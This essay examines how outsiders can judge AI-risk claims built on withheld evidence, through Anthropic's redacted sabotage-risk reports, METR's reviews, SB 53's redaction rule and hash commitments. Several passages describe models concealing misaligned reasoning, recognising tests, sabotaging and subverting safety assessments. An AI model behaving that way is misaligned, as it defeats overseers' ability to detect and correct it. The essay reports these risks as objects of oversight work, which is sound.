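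An immediate worldwide halt requires a stronger case. Some people would support one at a 10% risk of catastrophe, but those who would do so only at 90% have to take the difference between 10% and 90% largely on trust.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief published in May by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that policymakers do not have to ask experts for probabilities and recommends other ways of handling uncertainty. A legislator could ask Yudkowsky and MacAskill what each expects to see in the next two years that the other does not. Their answers would be useful even if neither could fully explain how he reached his estimate.

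## Redacted safety reports and outside reviewers

AI companies also ask the public to accept conclusions that rest partly on unpublished material. In a few cases they have let an outside organisation read that material and publish an opinion. This resembles Jessica Taylor's 2019 suggestion that a trusted go-between could vouch for a secret.

In 2025, Anthropic published a redacted report on "sabotage risk", its name for the risk that an AI system's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible for its model Claude Opus 4. It gave the complete text to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that began as ARC Evals. Christiano wrote his 2023 argument for sharing test results for the ARC Evals team.

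The exercise was a trial run, since Anthropic's policy did not yet require such a report for a model of this ability. It therefore shows little about how either side would behave if a bad verdict could stop a release.

### What Anthropic blacked out

Anthropic said it redacted some passages because they would have directly increased the risk of misuse, and others because they would have revealed commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit".

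METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) described the redacted passages as containing technical details of how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and how far its internal research had got. The redactions were fairly small, and Anthropic marked each one where it occurred. METR valued the marks because they let it assure readers that the redactions did not affect the rest of the text. Readers of an essay that ends with "there is more I cannot tell you" have no such assurance, and cannot tell which step of the argument the missing part supports.

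Anthropic asked METR to judge the redactions on four points:

- their general nature and scope
- whether METR agreed with the published reasons for them
- whether they struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency
- whether any of them was material to METR's disagreements with the report

METR approved of the redactions on balance. It thought publishing the missing details would plausibly help Anthropic's competitors and would do little or nothing for transparency or safety.

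The question about materiality is the most useful to an outsider, because a company can have a good reason to hide a fact that would overturn its conclusion. METR found that only one group of redactions affected its assessment. These passages explained how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between an earlier model and Opus 4, and how Opus 4 differed from its successor, Opus 4.1. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise them. The final report therefore told readers that METR had received an estimate of growth in "effective compute", a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in method. Readers didn't get the number, but they knew what kind of evidence was missing and which conclusions it supported.

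### What METR could see and check

The formal review began on 20 August 2025 and ended with a report dated 28 October. METR received much more material than the public did. Anthropic at first let only a small team at METR read it, and later gave access to METR's other core staff.

| Material | What METR received | What the public received |
|---|---|---|
| The risk report | Full text | Text with marked gaps |
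| Anthropic's internal review of the report | Unredacted draft | Redacted version |
| Answers to METR's checklist | All the answers | The questions only |
| Growth in effective compute | The estimate and some of the method | A statement that METR had received it |
| Employee interview | One conversation | METR's summary of the result |

The checklist addressed the problem of selected evidence. METR listed ten assumptions its judgement would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. One was that Anthropic had shared everything researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's abilities could be. A company can defend leaving something out of a report as a choice about what to include, but falsely confirming this assumption would be a lie. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that someone who knew an answer was false might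 object.

METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal chat system, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's.

One interview is a weak check. If 30% of the relevant employees would recognise a particular false answer, interviewing one of them at random would miss it 70% of the time, while interviewing ten would miss it less than 3% of the time. Employees who volunteer at their employer's invitation may also be less critical than their colleagues. An online commenter nevertheless thought the interview was a good way to calm fears that developers lie about their safety testing, and the method could do that if reviewers interviewed more people.

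METR's follow-up questions produced a clearer result. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on what the model wrote in its chain of thought. Such pressure could teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Nobody has suggested that the first answer was dishonest, and Anthropic had apparently been mistaken about its own work. It found the mistake because an outsider who could see the answer asked for the evidence behind it.

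METR could read some claims but not check them. For example, it could not directly verify the estimates of effective compute, even though it called them material. METR added online that it often had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith, and that its current practices would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

### Where METR disagreed

An earlier draft of the review contained 6 significant and 17 minor issues. After Anthropic's revisions, the published version contained 3 significant and 9 minor ones, some of them new.

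METR's most important disagreement with Anthropic was over whether a model might act on a bad goal without putting it into words. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that the model might conceal its reasoning naturally, or learn to in training, and so never need to write down a plan to deceive. METR also thought the model might recognise tests more easily than Anthropic claimed, and that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage.

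METR supported its main objection with confidential answers from Anthropic. It told readers that, according to those answers, training had pushed these models to a limited extent towards hiding misaligned reasoning. This summary let readers follow the objection without seeing the details. METR still agreed that the overall risk was low. The disagreement slightly reduced its confidence, but experience with earlier models and the model's limited abilities reassured it.

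METR publicly named the claims it doubted and said how much each doubt mattered, which makes its agreement with the other claims more informative. If it had endorsed everything, an outsider could not have told whether it had reviewed the claims carefully or was just being polite.

### Repeating the exercise in 2026

METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. One was dated 11 February, and Anthropic shared the other on 3 March. METR published both reviews with an appendix on how they differed. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, METR found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would have helped in places.

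In May, METR (2026) published two reviews of the section on automated research in a broader Anthropic risk report. It could draw on what it had learned in the previous review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists a copy of the Opus 4.6 report with five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A returning reviewer can notice when a new answer conflicts with an old one.

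Both reviews appeared before Anthropic had finished updating the public reports. METR expected the public versions to include the changes it had seen, though the wording of the May changes might differ. It said it would publish another review if any differences affected its opinion. Readers therefore have to trust METR to notice if a company shows its reviewer one document and the public another.

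METR also piloted a broader arrangement with several companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Companies had previously required METR to submit certain evaluation reports for their approval, and METR thought the new terms were a meaningful improvement. But METR acknowledges in the report that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave without anyone announcing that it had taken part. Companies could also remove private details about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing detail highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

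If companies can leave a review without the public knowing, the published results can be misleading even when the reviewer is honest. Suppose 20 of 100 companies have a serious problem that the reviewer would find, and 10 of those 20 leave before publication. The reviewer then reports on 90 companies and finds the problem in 10 of them, or 11%, when the true figure is 20%. If the reviewer published the names of all the companies that started, readers could ask why ten were missing.

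### What California lets companies hide

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), enacted on 29 September 2025, includes a rule about redactions. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the enacted text, shows that the Act covers developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they manage catastrophic risk and, for each new model, summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.

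A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must then describe the character and justification of the redaction, as far as the reason for redacting allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

This rule is looser than METR's approach in one respect. METR asked whether hiding a commercial detail was worth the loss of transparency, but SB 53 only requires a developer to show that the redaction is necessary to protect the trade secret. A developer could also describe a redaction in very little detail by claiming that more would reveal the secret. The Act limits abuse by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

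The redaction clause doesn't require anyone outside the company to read the full text. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators narrowed the bill to address opposition, partly by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, but those summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The retained full copy would help an investigator after an accident, but not a citizen who wants to know beforehand whether the redacted part matters.

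SB 53 does not apply to essays by people who expect catastrophe, but these writers could voluntarily adopt its main duties by stating what kind of material they left out and why, and by keeping a full copy that someone could later examine.

### Sealing a text without showing it

Keeping a copy is useful only if its owner cannot secretly change it. A cryptographic commitment solves this with a hash function, a public procedure that turns a document of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing a single comma produces a completely different hash. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from its hash or to find two documents with the same hash.

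1. The author finishes the text and adds a long random number to it.
2. The author runs the text and the number through the hash function together.
3. The author publishes the hash somewhere that outsiders can record the date.
4. Later, the author releases the text and the random number, and anyone can run the same function and compare the result with the published hash.

The random number keeps outsiders from working out the redacted text by guessing. Suppose a company left it out and published the hash of a redacted sentence saying how many times more computation training had used than before. A competitor who could guess the wording could try every value from 1.0 to 100.0 in steps of 0.1, only 991 attempts, and see which one matched. With a random 128-bit number in the text, each of those guesses would have about 3 × 10³⁸ possible versions.

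A matching hash proves that the author had this exact text when the hash appeared. The text may still be false, and the author may have sealed others. For example, someone could write ten forecasts of when AGI will arrive, one for each year from 2027 to 2036, and publish a hash of each. If AGI arrives in 2031, they can reveal only the 2031 forecast, which will impress readers who don't know about the other nine. To prevent this, the author can number the hashes in a single public list and promise to reveal every text by a stated date. Readers can then treat any text still hidden after that date as a failure.

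The same method could guard against later edits to MIRI's private estimates of its projects' chances of success, or to a researcher's private account of how AGI will arrive.

### The sealed flaws of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has used commitments on a large scale to support claims about software flaws. In April 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues) reported that the company's new model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used programs. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, so publishing details of the rest would have helped attackers. The researchers acknowledged that withholding these details made some of their claims hard to verify.

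Carlini and colleagues therefore published hashes of documents describing some of the unpatched flaws and the working attacks on them. The targets included web browsers, a smartphone lock screen, cryptography libraries and the Linux kernel. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. They noted in a footnote that a hash proves nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty".

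In May Anthropic began a public ledger with a hash for each flaw it had reported or planned to report. At first, an entry shows only the hash and a date. It shows the status and estimated severity once Anthropic has reported the flaw to the maintainers, and the project and type of flaw when the disclosure period ends. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed 7,349 entries. By then it had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers and knew that they had patched 629.

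Anthropic's dashboard doesn't show how many commitments Anthropic has opened, but its lists of public security advisories identify at least 90 findings by project. That is just over 1% of the ledger, and the true number is probably higher because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without issuing an advisory. It is harder to tell how many of the original April hashes Anthropic has opened, because the April post used the 224-bit version of the hash function and the ledger uses the 512-bit version, so readers cannot match the two lists by comparing strings.

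Outsiders have used the ledger to question Anthropic's figures. In June the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings that were still sealed after a 90-day deadline. This did not necessarily break Anthropic's April promise, which allowed up to 45 more days. About three months later, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixed findings in the ledger when the dashboard showed 421 patches. He also counted more withdrawn entries (245) than fixed ones, and doubted Anthropic's claim that over 90% of reviewed findings were real.

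A withdrawn entry isn't necessarily a mistake. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company withdraws an entry when it retracts a finding, when someone already knew of the flaw, or when an edit to the details gives the finding a new hash. Until Anthropic reveals a finding, readers can't tell which reason applies. But Garrity could count the withdrawals because Anthropic never removes a hash from the list, which also prevents it from sealing thousands of claims and making the bad ones disappear.

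The dates on the ledger are weaker evidence than the hashes. Anthropic notes that the commitment date comes from its own records and may be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. Outsiders can be sure only that a text existed by the time its hash became public. Garrity found that Anthropic had updated the ledger in large batches, so the dates it gave for revealing findings did not always match the day readers could first see those findings.

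The documented contents of each sealed file include the flaw's location, a technical description and the steps to reproduce it, which together are very hard to guess. They do not include a random number, but someone sealing a short forecast about AI would need to add one to keep it from being guessed.

Opening a commitment works well for software because a programmer can run the steps to check whether the flaw exists, and because a patch eventually makes publication much safer. No patch can make it safer to publish an argument about how to build AGI, so its author might never think publication safe, or might think so only after somebody had built AGI, when a warning would be too late.

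An author who withholds an argument could publish a cryptographic hash of the full text. Before giving an opinion, a cleared reviewer would confirm that the hash matched the document they had read. If the author later released the text, the public could check that it was the same one. A company could do this with an unredacted risk report. The hash would establish which version the reviewer saw and make later changes detectable in the copy that SB 53 requires the company to keep. The Act's redaction clause does not require a hash.

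### Who chooses the reviewer

Anthropic chose METR, defined the questions about redactions and decided what to share. Anthropic also read METR's review before publication, under their nondisclosure agreement. METR said that Anthropic made no changes, and that both sides informally understood that this step was meant to prevent leaks, not to give the company control over conclusions.

METR's review does not mention whether Anthropic paid for it. Even an unpaid reviewer depends on the company for future access and might lose it after harsh verdicts. METR's published objections are some evidence against undue deference, but they did not threaten the report's main conclusion. Reviewers would face a harder test if confidential evidence convinced them that a model was too dangerous to release.

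The Mythos Preview findings allow a rough comparison between reviewers a company hires and people with no obligation to it. Anthropic hired six security firms to examine the model's findings. The model and the firms both rated the severity of 1,868 findings. By my calculation from Anthropic's published table, the model rated 77% of these as high or critical, and the firms rated 76% that way.

Garrity looked at findings that the software's own maintainers had rated. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

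The gap shows that a company's chosen reviewers can agree closely with it while other qualified people do not, so a reader should want to hear from both. It doesn't show that payment biased the firms, because the two samples are different and Anthropic points out that maintainers often apply project-specific rules that the model cannot see.

### Reviewing a test result and reviewing an intuition

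METR could review Anthropic's report because Anthropic had divided its conclusion into parts. The report made three general claims about the model and examined nine ways it might cause harm. METR rated each for the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and its own agreement. Where an answer seemed inadequate, METR could ask for a document or a measurement. It had also tested Claude models itself, so it did not depend on Anthropic for all its evidence.

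A person with an inarticulate intuition about AI catastrophe has no unredacted version to give a reviewer. The reviewer would have to draw the argument out in conversation, as Ngo tried with Yudkowsky, and might end up reviewing their own reconstruction. Someone with a withheld argument could supply a text, but much of it would concern systems that nobody has built. A reviewer of an argument about superintelligence may be unable to name experiments that would support or undermine it, whereas the MAUD Committee could do so for the secret calculation it was checking.

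This problem arose in a mild form in the Anthropic review. METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether a model could conceal a goal without ever reasoning about it in words, and no evidence available to both settled the question. METR relied instead on experience with earlier models, which is a reasonable guide to a slightly better model but a poor guide to a far more capable one. Anthropic expected that models in the fairly near future might be able to subvert many of its assessments. It also declined to give a precise probability of catastrophe, because its staff did not understand the possible routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on a figure.

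A reviewer of a withheld argument about AGI could still answer METR's question about materiality by estimating the risk with and without the secret step. The answer would be more informative if it came from two reviewers, one who already expected catastrophe and one who did not. If both raised their estimates substantially after reading the same sealed text, outsiders would have a good reason to raise theirs. If only the first did, the argument might depend on assumptions the reviewers did not share, which they could try to identify in public without revealing the secret.
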